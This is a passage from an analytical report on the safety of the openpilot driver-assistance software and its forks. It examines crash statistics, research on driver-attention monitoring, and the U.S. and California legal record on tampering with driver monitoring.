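| Engaged miles (56%) | 232 million | 0.86 | 0.10–3.1 |
| Recent miles (a quarter) | 104 million | 1.9 | 0.23–7.0 |
| Recent engaged miles | 58 million | 3.4 | 0.42–12 |

Different reasonable assumptions can put the estimate at less than half the national rate or at three times that rate. If openpilot was not engaged in either fatal crash, the estimate for engaged driving would be zero.

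The crash count is also incomplete. PE26007 concerns collisions with vehicles ahead, so the five crashes would not include a car that left the road or hit a pedestrian, while the national rate includes every kind of fatal crash. The count also omits unreported crashes.

Another difficulty is that people seem to use openpilot mostly on highways, which have few pedestrians, little cross traffic, and a much lower rate of deaths per mile than the average for all roads. The cars are also fairly new, because the device needs modern electronic steering. Newer cars on highways should have a death rate well below the national average even without driver assistance.

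Carmakers have made similar comparisons to their own advantage. In a letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026), lawmakers cited a Reuters investigation and complained that Tesla had used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" to promote its Full Self-Driving system.

The fatal crash rate for forks can't be calculated, because nobody has published how far people drive with them. Suppose forks account for a tenth of the 414.6 million miles, and that one of the two fatal crashes involved a fork and the other official openpilot. The fork rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles and the official rate 0.27, a ninefold difference. If forks account for half of the miles, the two rates would be identical. Even a ninefold difference would be weak evidence, because if forks were exactly as safe as official openpilot and accounted for a tenth of the miles, there would still be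 a 19% chance that at least one of two fatal crashes involved a fork.

### The same crash in unmodified cars

Stopped vehicles were a problem for driver assistance long before this investigation, including in cars whose owners had changed nothing.

NHTSA spent nearly three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. When it moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022, it knew of 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, according to Fortune (2022). NHTSA closed the analysis on April 25, 2024, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). By then the agency had examined 956 crashes, in which 29 people died. It linked 467 of the crashes to Tesla's software, the business news site Quartz reported.

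NHTSA concluded that Autopilot made drivers more confident without requiring enough of their attention. Quartz reported that the agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse of the system played an apparent role". No fork was involved. Tesla wrote the software and supplied it with weak driver monitoring.

After studying 956 crashes, NHTSA linked about half of them to Autopilot. It may well exclude some of the five openpilot crashes in PE26007 too, once it learns what was controlling each car. Five crashes are too few to predict how many from the Autopilot proportion.

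The two Ford crashes resemble the openpilot crashes even more closely. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a Mustang Mach-E in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit the back of a stationary Honda CR-V at about 9:50 p.m. on February 24, 2024, and the CR-V overturned. Another Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle in Philadelphia. The trade publication Automotive Dive reported that both cars were going more than 70 mph at night with BlueCruise engaged, and that neither the drivers nor the system braked before impact.

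| Crash | System | Speed | Vehicle struck | What is known about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2026 | Apparently FrogPilot | Not public | Parked police SUV | Accused of driving on MDMA |
| Missouri, 2025 | Comma.ai device, version not public | About 82 mph | Vehicle ahead | Reportedly asleep |
| Utah, 2026 | Openpilot, version not public | About 56 mph | Stopped sedan | Not public |
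| San Antonio, 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | Over 70 mph | Stationary CR-V | Often looked away, did not brake |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Ford BlueCruise | Over 70 mph | Stationary vehicle | Did not brake |

The NTSB (2026) published its report on the Ford crashes on March 31. The safety issues it lists include alcohol-impaired driving, the limits of Ford's driver monitoring, and the lack of federal rules on recording data.

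According to the NTSB, Ford's system timed how long the driver looked away from the road, but a brief look ahead reset the timer. If such a system gave an alert after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for four seconds and at the road for half a second would never trigger it, despite looking away for almost 90% of the time. The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away and only briefly at the road, and Ford's monitoring, working as built, let him or her continue at over 70 mph. The NTSB concluded that monitoring should assess the pattern of glances over a longer period.

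### What would show that a modification caused a crash

A fork causes a crash only if it differs from official openpilot in a relevant way and the official version would have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Nobody has shown either for the Louisiana RAV4 crash. Official openpilot also has trouble with stationary vehicles, as comma.ai warns, and so did Autopilot and BlueCruise.

One of the five crashes apparently involved a fork, but that also means little. If a fifth of all comma.ai devices run forks, we would expect one in five crashes to involve a fork by chance alone. The true share of devices running forks could be higher or lower.

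The crashes in unmodified cars do not rule out added risk from the forks, however. A fork with weaker driver monitoring could make the same kind of crash more common, and each crash would look just like one in an unmodified car. Only a higher crash rate would show the difference, and nobody can calculate that rate without knowing how far people drive with each version.

The right comparison also depends on what counts as the modification, since fitting the kit is itself a change to the car. Investigators would compare FrogPilot with official openpilot, but they would have to compare the kit with Toyota's own driver assistance. Toyota's system might have kept the driver more involved, or the RAV4 might still have hit the police SUV.

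The most useful evidence about a single crash would be the exact software version, its settings, and a record of the half minute before impact. That record should show whether openpilot was engaged, what the driver camera detected, which warnings sounded, which commands reached the car, and whether factory emergency braking was available. The NTSB found that, without federal requirements to record such data, information about the Ford crashes was inconsistent and inaccessible to police, regulators and even the carmaker. A comma.ai device may hold much of the evidence needed, if the device survives the crash and its owner or a court makes the data available.

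Open-source software also allows a test that would be difficult with a closed factory system. Investigators could feed the camera images from just before a crash into both the fork and official openpilot, then compare when each detected the obstacle and how hard each tried to brake. The comparison would become less reliable once one version braked and the other didn't, because the images were recorded at the car's actual speed. But if neither version reacted until it was too late, the fork's driving code probably made no difference. If the official version would have sounded an alarm ten seconds earlier, that would be strong evidence against the fork.

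To learn whether forks are more dangerous in general, researchers would need to know how many miles each version drove while engaged, broken down by road type and car model. They would also need data on far more crashes. If forks and official openpilot drove equal distances and forks had twice the crash rate, researchers would need about 70 crashes in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two known fatal crashes in 414.6 million miles, that could take more than 14 billion miles. Researchers would do better to count more common events, such as airbag deployments or times when a driver had to brake hard for a stopped vehicle that openpilot had not slowed for.

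## Studies of drivers: what attention monitoring contributes

When an owner weakens openpilot's driver monitoring, any added danger comes from the driver's behavior, because the system still detects a stopped truck as well as it did before. Without alerts, the driver may look away more often or for longer. Researchers have filmed people using factory Level 2 systems for weeks at a time, and their results give some idea of the benefit the owner loses.

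### Why drivers stop watching

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Psychologists call the ability to do so vigilance, and it declines during long periods of passive watching. Trust makes the problem worse. A driver who has seen the car take the same curve fifty times has good reason to expect it to do so again. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues define overtrust as expecting more of a system than it can do, and they warn that overtrusting drivers may watch the road too little.

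Handing over the steering has a separate effect on where drivers look. People who steer look where they are going because they need the information to guide their hands. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, this link between gaze and hands breaks down when the car steers. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites studies of hands-off Level 2 driving in which people's gaze wandered more and fell less often on the center of the road.

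Driver monitoring is meant to reverse this decline, but it can check only the driver's hands or eyes, so designers have to hope that a driver who passes the check is also paying attention.

### A month of reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues from the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used a Level 2 system before. Autopilot monitored their attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel. Its first reminder was a silent message and a flashing light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, the car sounded one tone, then two, then a continuous tone while it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

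The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles on Autopilot, and 98% ended at the silent stage. From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of silent reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, or about one every three miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. The drivers had apparently learned how long they could ignore the wheel before a reminder escalated.

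Whether they also learned to respond faster depends on the measure. Silent reminders ended about 0.4 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first. But in both weeks, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back, and by the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner. Around the time of a silent reminder, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share they spent on things like eating or handling a phone rose by 9 points.

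The silent reminder was also a poor way to get people to look at the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before it appeared, 56% of the time while it was showing, and 74% afterward. When the reminder appeared, the share of time they spent looking at the central screen rose from 12% to 32%, presumably because they were reading the message. In the few cases that escalated, the silent stage lasted 13 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 410 m.

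The last stage seems to have worked better. Drivers had nine lockouts in the first week and one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter misuse. This is plausible, but 12 of the 16 lockouts involved the same person. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. The sensor responds to force, so it can miss a resting hand. The 16 lockouts therefore don't show that Autopilot protected 16 inattentive drivers.

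The larger gap in the study is that nobody drove without reminders. Distraction around the time of the reminders increased over the month, but distraction might have increased more without them.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 people in the Boston area who drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, also used a steering-wheel sensor. The researchers used video of highway driving to record how often people handled a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did anything else that took their eyes and hands. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, which split the drivers into three groups. Only group C had escalating reminders, with increasingly urgent tones and an icon that turned from amber to red.

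| Share of time distracted | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but within a month they were less careful. Drivers in group C were distracted for about a third of their time with the system on, although they should have done best if escalating reminders kept people attentive.

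That doesn't show that escalation backfires, because the researchers had trained group C differently, stressing the system's benefits, and it drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* quotes Reagan as saying "we couldn't say for sure they were related to the software changes".

Group B provides the best argument against relying on a wheel sensor. In the last two weeks its drivers were distracted for almost a quarter of their time with Pilot Assist, mostly by things like eating and grooming, yet the researchers never saw both hands leave the wheel. A sensor that checks only for hands would have found nothing wrong. (The figure comes from just 0.6 hours of driving, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.)

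A camera can detect a driver looking down, and the IIHS wants systems to check both eyes and hands. None of the 14 systems rated in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* met all of the IIHS's monitoring requirements. BMW disagrees about the method and told Quartz that its own tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the driver camera. BMW was answering criticism of its product, but it already had the camera in the car and would have had little reason to leave it off if the benefit were obvious.

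Nkusi and colleagues tested a camera-based monitor under harder conditions. In a driving simulator, 45 people each made five 25-minute city trips on different days, using a hands-free Level 2 system. The monitor warned drivers who looked away for five seconds at a stretch or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. The second rule would catch the repeated short glances that Ford's timer missed before the San Antonio crash. The researchers left a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach and asked participants to make the trip comfortable for themselves.

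Near the end of the fifth trip, the system failed without warning. It did not slow for a 10 km/h sign or the construction barrier beyond it, though the display still showed it as active. Of the 22 drivers whose automation had worked faultlessly until then, 19 did nothing until they had passed the sign. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two hit the obstacle. With so few drivers, the true collision rate could be anywhere from 1% to 29%. Still, the attention monitor did not make these drivers ready to take over, even though it was better than the monitors in most cars on the road.

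The monitor may well have limited how much the drivers looked away. Their eyes were off the road about 20% of the time on every trip, with no significant increase. Individual glances seemed to get longer up to the fourth trip, although the researchers did not test this trend statistically.

The other 23 people drove with a system that handed back control five times per trip, with four seconds' notice. They trusted it less and looked at the instrument display more. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering the system's limits improved how drivers intervened. This supports comma.ai engineers' worry that people stop watching when errors become rare.

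Drivers may not need to keep their hands on the wheel if a camera checks their eyes. Nkusi and colleagues cite research suggesting that hands-free systems with gaze monitoring may be as safe as hands-on systems. But every driver in their own experiment was both hands-free and monitored, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either condition.

### Alerts that drivers don't want

Subaru's DriverFocus system watches the driver through a camera even when no automation is on. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (2025), Cox, Teoh and Cicchino surveyed 3,475 owners. They found that 87% drove with it on for all or most trips, and 70% would want it again. Only 4% had turned it off in their personal settings, most often because it gave too many alerts. These results probably overstate how well drivers accept the system, because only 1.7% of the owners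 Subaru invited completed the survey, and most of them were over 60.

The survey asked owners what they had been doing when they got an alert but felt they were not distracted. About half (52%) said they had been changing lanes, which requires looking to the side. But 37% had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which the monitor should catch. Better engineering can reduce complaints about alerts during lane changes, but it can't do much about complaints over alerts that were correct.

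Some of the drivers most annoyed by alerts get so many because they often look away. The owners who use forks to remove monitoring may therefore be the ones who needed it most. If so, the average benefit across all drivers would understate what these owners lose.

*TriDrive* (2026), by Wang, Yang and colleagues, is the closest thing to a study of openpilot's monitor in ordinary use. They built a rival monitor that also considers the road and the car's movement, so that it can treat a glance at a phone differently when the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing. Fourteen people drove the same route in their own cars with each monitor, on identical-looking devices, without knowing which was which. On seven-point scales, they rated the new monitor's warnings 2.67 points higher for timeliness and 1.79 higher for appropriateness, but also 1.17 higher for annoyance. Seven preferred the new monitor,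 four preferred openpilot's, and three saw no difference.

Wang and colleagues also compared the new monitor with a model that imitates openpilot's warnings, using recorded moments that human raters had judged. They scored each by how reliably it ranked a moment that deserved a warning above one that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In manual driving, the new monitor scored 0.725 and the imitation of openpilot scored 0.563. With driver assistance engaged, the situation for which comma.ai designed its monitor, the imitation scored higher, at 0.746 to 0.664. Only 32 of the moments with assistance engaged deserved a warning, so this result could easily change with more data. The researchers say that none of this establishes a reduction in crashes.

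An earlier experiment with openpilot, *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021), also looked at gaze, reaction time and trust. Its drivers, staff from a driving center and two universities, wore eye-tracking glasses in a RAV4 at a test site while a supervisor sat ready to take over.

### From glances to crashes

None of these studies counted crashes on real roads. To count those, researchers have used insurance claims and police reports, which cover far more driving but contain almost nothing about the driver's attention.

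The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of the IIHS, compares insurance claims for cars with and without particular features. In an early bulletin, HLDI interpreted claims for Nissans as evidence that the company's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes. Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024) summarizes HLDI's less encouraging findings from 2021. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding Level 2 brought no further reduction. On BMWs, emergency braking was associated with a 13% reduction and the addition of adaptive cruise control with a 25% reduction, but lane centering brought no further reduction. Work Truck notes that HLDI's data do not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on.

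Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states to look specifically at highways and at the types of crash that Level 2 might prevent. On highways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone. But the difference was 43% on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where people seldom use the system. Something else must explain at least part of that difference, perhaps the kind of person who pays for the option. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant difference in crashes from drifting out of the lane. IIHS (2024) described partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

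These results do not rule out harm from inattention, because drivers may use the systems for only a small share of their miles. In one Volvo trial, drivers had Pilot Assist on for only 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average. If BMW drivers used their system for 10% of highway miles, and using it doubled their crash risk during those miles, their overall highway crash rate would rise by just 10%. Cicchino's 95% interval for the BMWs runs from 32% fewer lane-departure crashes to 17% more, so the data could be consistent with a doubling of the risk while the system is on.

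These data are even less useful for judging what monitoring contributes, because both carmakers' systems required hands on the wheel, and there were no cars without that requirement to compare them with.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the studies of distraction. Some drivers may turn on the automation because they want to text, in which case the system didn't cause the distraction, though it may have prolonged it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety is examining this possibility with recordings of more than 230 drivers.

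### What removing the monitor would cost

A rough calculation shows how little we can infer about crashes from a change in distraction. Group C's drivers were distracted 31.8% of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 15.2% of the time without it. If drivers are k times as likely to crash when distracted as when attentive, and are distracted for a share p of the time, their crash rate is 1 + p(k − 1) times that of an always attentive driver. A monitor that closed the gap between 31.8% and 15.2% would therefore prevent 13% of crashes if k = 2 and 39% if k = 10.

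None of these studies measured k for Level 2 driving, and it probably varies enormously from moment to moment. While the system is driving well, a distracted driver may add almost no risk. When the system is heading for a stopped car it has not detected, avoiding a crash depends on whether the driver looks up in time. The studies also have not shown that any monitor reduces distraction by that much.

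Monitoring probably helps most with long lapses. A monitor can't prevent a short glance away at the wrong moment, but it can interrupt someone who has been reading messages for a minute. If it can also slow the car, it offers some protection to a driver who has fallen asleep, as the one in the Missouri crash reportedly had. An owner who removes the monitor loses this protection as well as the annoying alerts. I think the evidence points to a modest benefit for ordinary distraction and a larger one for sleep and prolonged phone use, but no crash data confirm either.

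No published study appears to have measured what happens when an owner removes driver monitoring. Openpilot would make this fairly easy to test, because researchers could change the monitoring without changing the driving software. They could randomly assign people to drive a simulator with or without monitoring, then stage a silent failure like the one Nkusi and colleagues used. If 9% of monitored drivers crashed, as in that study, and removing the monitor doubled the rate, the experiment would need about 450 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would miss the effect of self-selection unless researchers also recruited owners who had looked for a fork because the alerts bothered them.

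## The legal record: how regulators have responded

NHTSA first acted against comma.ai in October 2016, before the company had sold any devices. Openpilot is open source partly as a result.

### The comma one letter

The comma one was a $999 box that replaced the rearview mirror in certain Hondas and Acuras and added driver assistance. In a blog post that October, comma.ai said the box would not make a car autonomous and should be legal wherever Honda's own systems were. Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* quotes two safety guarantees from the post, neither of which dealt with a driver who had stopped watching the road. The driver could retake control at once with either pedal or the cancel button, and the device would steer and brake only within the limits of Honda's own system.

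NHTSA raised that problem in a letter dated October 27. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) reports that the agency saw a "high likelihood that some drivers" would use the product beyond its intended purpose. NHTSA urged comma.ai to delay sales until the company could ensure the device was safe. A special order sent with the letter required the company to answer 15 questions under oath by November 10 or risk a fine of $21,000 a day.

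Tatarevic's *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* goes through NHTSA's questions. Many were routine, such as how to install the device and when sales would begin. Others required safety work to answer. NHTSA asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device was safe, what testing supported that, and what would happen if someone plugged it into an unsupported car. Two questions concerned the mirror, which a federal safety standard requires. The Eno Center calls the device's position over the mirror a "fatal flaw", but comma.ai could have fixed it by mounting the device somewhere else, as it does today.

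Hotz cancelled the product the next day and complained that the agency had opened "with threats". NHTSA had warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective, according to Fortune (2016). But the agency had made no such finding. Tatarevic thought the company could have answered in a day.

That seems optimistic for the question about testing. Consumer Watchdog's *Why A Hacker Is Giving Away A Special Code That Turns Cars*, a repost of a Washington Post article, reports that comma.ai's kit had covered only about 5,000 miles and that Hotz said he couldn't afford the lawyers. The letter also raised a question of fairness, because *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA*, a blog post from the time, points out that much of it would have applied equally to Tesla and other carmakers with similar systems.

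### Did regulation push the product out of reach?

On November 30, 2016, comma.ai published its driving software and plans for a device to run it. Korosec (2016), in *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*, describes two aims: to get around regulators and to improve the software faster. Hotz told Korosec that the company had always wanted to own a network of cars, much as Google gives away Android to keep people on its network. Comma.ai might therefore have eventually opened its code even without the letter. But it did so only five weeks after cancelling the comma one, and Hotz told the Post that giving the code away was a workaround.

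At first the change probably kept the system out of many cars. A buyer could have installed the comma one at home, but the open version required a 3D printer, a particular Android phone and more effort. In the long run, the change made the software impossible to withdraw. Within half a day, people were working on versions for older Teslas and the Ford Fusion, and today's forks all descend from that release.

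The public also never got answers to the 15 questions. One asked what comma.ai was doing to ensure safe operation, including automatic shutoff. When the open version launched, Hotz said that the software would shut down and slow the car after six minutes if the driver did not actively keep it on. NHTSA's engineers would surely have asked about that limit, since a car at 65 mph travels 6.5 miles in six minutes.

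Comma.ai went back to selling hardware, and NHTSA is now investigating it in PE26007. The agency can demand records and seek a recall, but it can't retrieve copies of the code that have already spread. NHTSA's earlier letter seems to have sped up that spread, but open source did not make the agency's apparent inaction over the following decade inevitable.

### Is free software motor vehicle equipment?

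Hotz argued that NHTSA regulates commercial products and that he was exempt because he wasn't selling anything. He told a British car magazine that publishing plans was "a whole lot more like free speech" (Webber, 2016, *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit*). John Simpson of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog replied that the agency can also review free additions to cars.

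The wording of the law favors Simpson. NHTSA's powers cover "motor vehicle equipment", which the U.S. Code defines to include parts "manufactured or sold" to replace or improve a car's systems, or as an accessory or addition. Because of the "or", a part can qualify even if nobody sells it. Sales aren't part of the definition of a manufacturer either, except for importers, who must be importing for resale.

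It is less clear whether code counts as a "part." About a month before the comma one letter, NHTSA (2016) stated in an enforcement bulletin that it considers software and aftermarket software updates to be equipment. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, however, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. A developer who releases a free fork could argue that posting source code is not manufacturing. American appeals courts have treated source code as a form of speech, though they have also upheld restrictions on what code does when it runs. No court appears to have settled the question for driving software.

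If a fork is equipment, its author has a manufacturer's duties, including reporting safety defects to NHTSA and carrying out recalls. According to the bulletin, the agency can order a recall even when no safety standard covers the technology. A product is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including failures caused by "reasonably foreseeable" abuse by owners. A software fault whose cause engineers already know is a defect even if it has not yet caused a problem on the road.

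People who use Level 2 systems predictably look away, so comma.ai can't avoid responsibility by telling them not to. It is harder to say whether installing a fork with weak driver monitoring also counts as foreseeable abuse of the comma four. The device accepts software from any web address, and the company knows that people use forks. But comma.ai forbids forks from weakening the monitoring and bans violators from its servers. A court might decide that the fork's author alone is responsible for the fork.

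Recalls also work poorly without a company behind the product. A carmaker has money for repairs and records of its cars. A volunteer can publish a corrected version, but has no power to make anyone install it and may not know who is using the old one.

In 2017 the carmakers' trade association feared that its members would have to recall cars compromised by somebody else's software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *OEMs, aftermarket suppliers differ on NHTSA guidance* (2017). The U.S. Code treats a defect in equipment that came with the car as a defect in the car itself. It has no such rule for equipment that an owner adds later, which gives carmakers some protection.

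### The ban on disabling safety features

A separate law, section 30122 of the U.S. Code (*Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, 2023), bars manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly making "inoperative" a device or design feature installed to comply with a federal safety standard.

The list does not include ordinary owners. In a 2002 letter to a company that adapted vehicles for disabled drivers, NHTSA confirmed that the ban does not apply to people who modify their own vehicles, though state law may still prohibit the changes. A customizing shop counts as a repair business even if nothing is broken, and it is still liable if the owner requested the work. A shop that removed a required mirror to fit a comma one would therefore have violated the ban, but an owner who did the same work would not. In another letter, NHTSA said the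 ban also does not apply to companies that modify their own fleets in their own workshops.

The second limit is that section 30122 covers only equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard. No federal standard requires driver monitoring in a Level 2 car, so a repair shop could disable it for a paying customer without violating the section, although the shop might be liable under other laws if someone got hurt. In 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard that will require automatic emergency braking on new cars. Once a car is built to meet that standard, no shop may knowingly turn the feature off for use on the road.

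Fork developers are also hard to regulate because they usually don't install the software themselves. NHTSA has said that makers of aftermarket equipment may not install a product that takes a vehicle out of compliance. Usually the owner installs the fork by entering its web address, and owners are exempt from this rule.

If NHTSA followed the NTSB's recommendation and required driver monitoring in new Level 2 cars, section 30122 would bar repair shops and dealers, but not owners, from disabling it.

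The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill introduced in February, would require makers of automated driving systems to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The requirement would extend to systems meant for cars that did not come with them, but only at Level 3 and above, which seems to leave out openpilot, a Level 2 system. The Center for Auto Safety (2026) told a House subcommittee that this would write a "Level 2 Loophole" into federal law.

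In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) considered a broader bill that would have NHTSA identify the ten most common legal modifications to passenger cars. The agency would also study how they affect driver assistance, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*. The study would be useful for modifications such as raised suspensions, which can change a camera's view. But openpilot is unlikely to be among the ten, since only about 30,000 comma.ai devices are under investigation.

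### Autopilot Buddy and the phone holder

Autopilot Buddy was a magnetic piece of plastic that clipped to a Tesla's steering wheel and imitated the force of a hand. Its seller advertised it as a "nag reduction device". In June 2018 NHTSA sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, giving it ten days to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States. In its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), NHTSA called such devices motor vehicle equipment and said this one could put other road users at risk.

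This was an easier case than the comma one because the product's only purpose was to defeat a safeguard, one company sold it, and nobody could claim that a piece of plastic was speech.

Even so, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1313 (Ashby)* (2024) found Autopilot Buddy back on sale six years later, described as a "Tesla cellphone holder" that attaches to the steering wheel. A fact sheet from the Office of Senator Angelique V. Ashby, who wrote the bill, links to other shops selling similar products, including one whose web address still contains the words "nag reduction". Amazon and Alibaba have removed listings for such devices, according to Jalopnik's *California Bans 'Defeat Devices'*. There are no sales figures from before and after the letter, so the letter may have reduced sales without ending them. Drivers can also improvise, and the committee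 mentions forums that recommend water bottles and hair clips.

Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1313* (2024) has banned using, buying, possessing, making, selling or advertising a device specifically designed to interfere with driver monitoring. A separate clause bans equipping a vehicle with a device that is "being used for" this purpose, however it is labeled. Under that clause, a phone holder that presses on the wheel to fool the sensor would be illegal, and a wedged water bottle probably would be too.

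Tesla and the carmakers' association supported the bill. The group Oakland Privacy objected that the bill could stop people from covering cameras that record them in their own cars, and the committee pointed to a lawsuit alleging that Tesla employees had shared customers' private videos. Legislators narrowed the ban to interference with monitoring that operates while driver assistance is in use. They also limited the sales ban to purpose-built devices, so that mirrored sunglasses would stay legal.

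The fine is small, at up to $100 for a first offense and $250 for a third, before surcharges that multiply it. A police officer also has to notice the device. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1315 (Cabaldon)* (2026) cites interview research in which drivers defeated monitoring with steering-wheel weights, but the interviews took place before the ban, so they can't show whether the ban works.

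Legislators seem to have written the law with gadgets in mind, and it fits software badly. A comma four running a fork without driver monitoring is certainly a device, but it is unclear whether it is "specifically designed" to interfere with monitoring or just lacks it. Official openpilot could also violate the law, because it lets some drivers take their hands off the wheel in cars whose makers require hands on, and the exemption for enhancements covers only those consistent with the original manufacturer's safety standards. Under a strict reading, a camera-based monitor might count as interference with a weaker wheel sensor, which would be perverse given the evidence that wheel sensors miss a great deal of distraction.

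### A ban that covers every person

The federal ban on tampering with emission controls does cover owners. The Clean Air Act forbids "any person" to knowingly remove or disable a car's emission controls after its sale, so an owner who removes a diesel particulate filter at home breaks federal law, even though the same owner can legally remove the airbags. The Act also forbids making, selling or installing parts whose principal effect is to bypass emission controls, if the person knows or should know how buyers will use them.

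Tampering remained common anyway. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated from its own investigations that people had removed emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over roughly a decade, about 15% of those originally certified with the controls. The agency expected the altered trucks to emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes.

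These figures show that a law can cover everyone and still be violated hundreds of thousands of times. They don't show that the ban failed, since nobody knows how many owners would have tampered without it. The EPA can't inspect every truck, so it has concentrated on the companies that make and sell the parts and the engine software, since one such company may supply thousands of trucks.

Owners could tamper with driver monitoring more or less often than with emission controls. A diesel owner may gain engine power and avoid expensive repairs, while other people breathe most of the pollution. Someone who disables driver monitoring only avoids its alerts, and risks being hurt if the car crashes. But removing a filter takes tools and money, while changing a software fork may take a few minutes and cost nothing.

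### The right to break a software lock

Some rules that affect vehicle safety come from copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits people from bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted software, including software in products they own. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The Librarian first exempted vehicle software in 2015 and has renewed the exemption since, most recently in 2024.

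The exemption lets people bypass a software lock when this is necessary for the diagnosis, repair or "lawful modification" of a vehicle function. Since 2018, owners have been allowed to have someone else do the work. The exemption covers the act of bypassing, but the Librarian of Congress has no power to legalize the sale or distribution of tools for it, so an owner may have the right to bypass a lock but no legal way to get the tools.

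In 2015 the EPA opposed the exemption because it expected owners to use it to defeat emission controls. The Department of Transportation raised concerns about safety and cybersecurity. Supporters replied that copyright law was the wrong way to address these problems and that the agencies had their own laws. The Librarian granted the exemption but delayed it for a year so that the agencies could prepare. Under its terms, the exemption is no defense against other laws, including transportation and environmental rules.

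The exemption's supporters had the better argument in principle, because locks on copyrighted code also obstruct mechanics and safety researchers. But their argument assumes that other laws prohibit dangerous modifications. The exemption covers "lawful modification", which means any modification those laws don't prohibit, and federal safety law places almost no limits on owners. Tampering with emissions controls is illegal, so the exemption doesn't cover it. But an owner who bypasses a lock to weaken driver monitoring may well qualify in a state with no rule like California's.

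Openpilot has mostly avoided the issue because many cars accept its commands without any lock and its own license allows changes. Some newer cars, including several Toyotas, reject messages that lack a cryptographic signature. As this spreads, owners may need to extract secret keys from their cars before they can use openpilot, and the exemption will matter much more.

### A recall that owners could reverse

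In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, an over-the-air software update, made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was enough. It had learned of crashes in updated cars. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it.

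Nobody needed a fork for this, because Tesla had put the choice in the settings menu. Tesla also controlled that menu, so NHTSA could press one company to make the setting permanent, and another update could apply the change across the fleet. A regulator dealing with openpilot could get comma.ai to change the official version, but anyone who preferred the old behavior could keep it or restore it in a fork.

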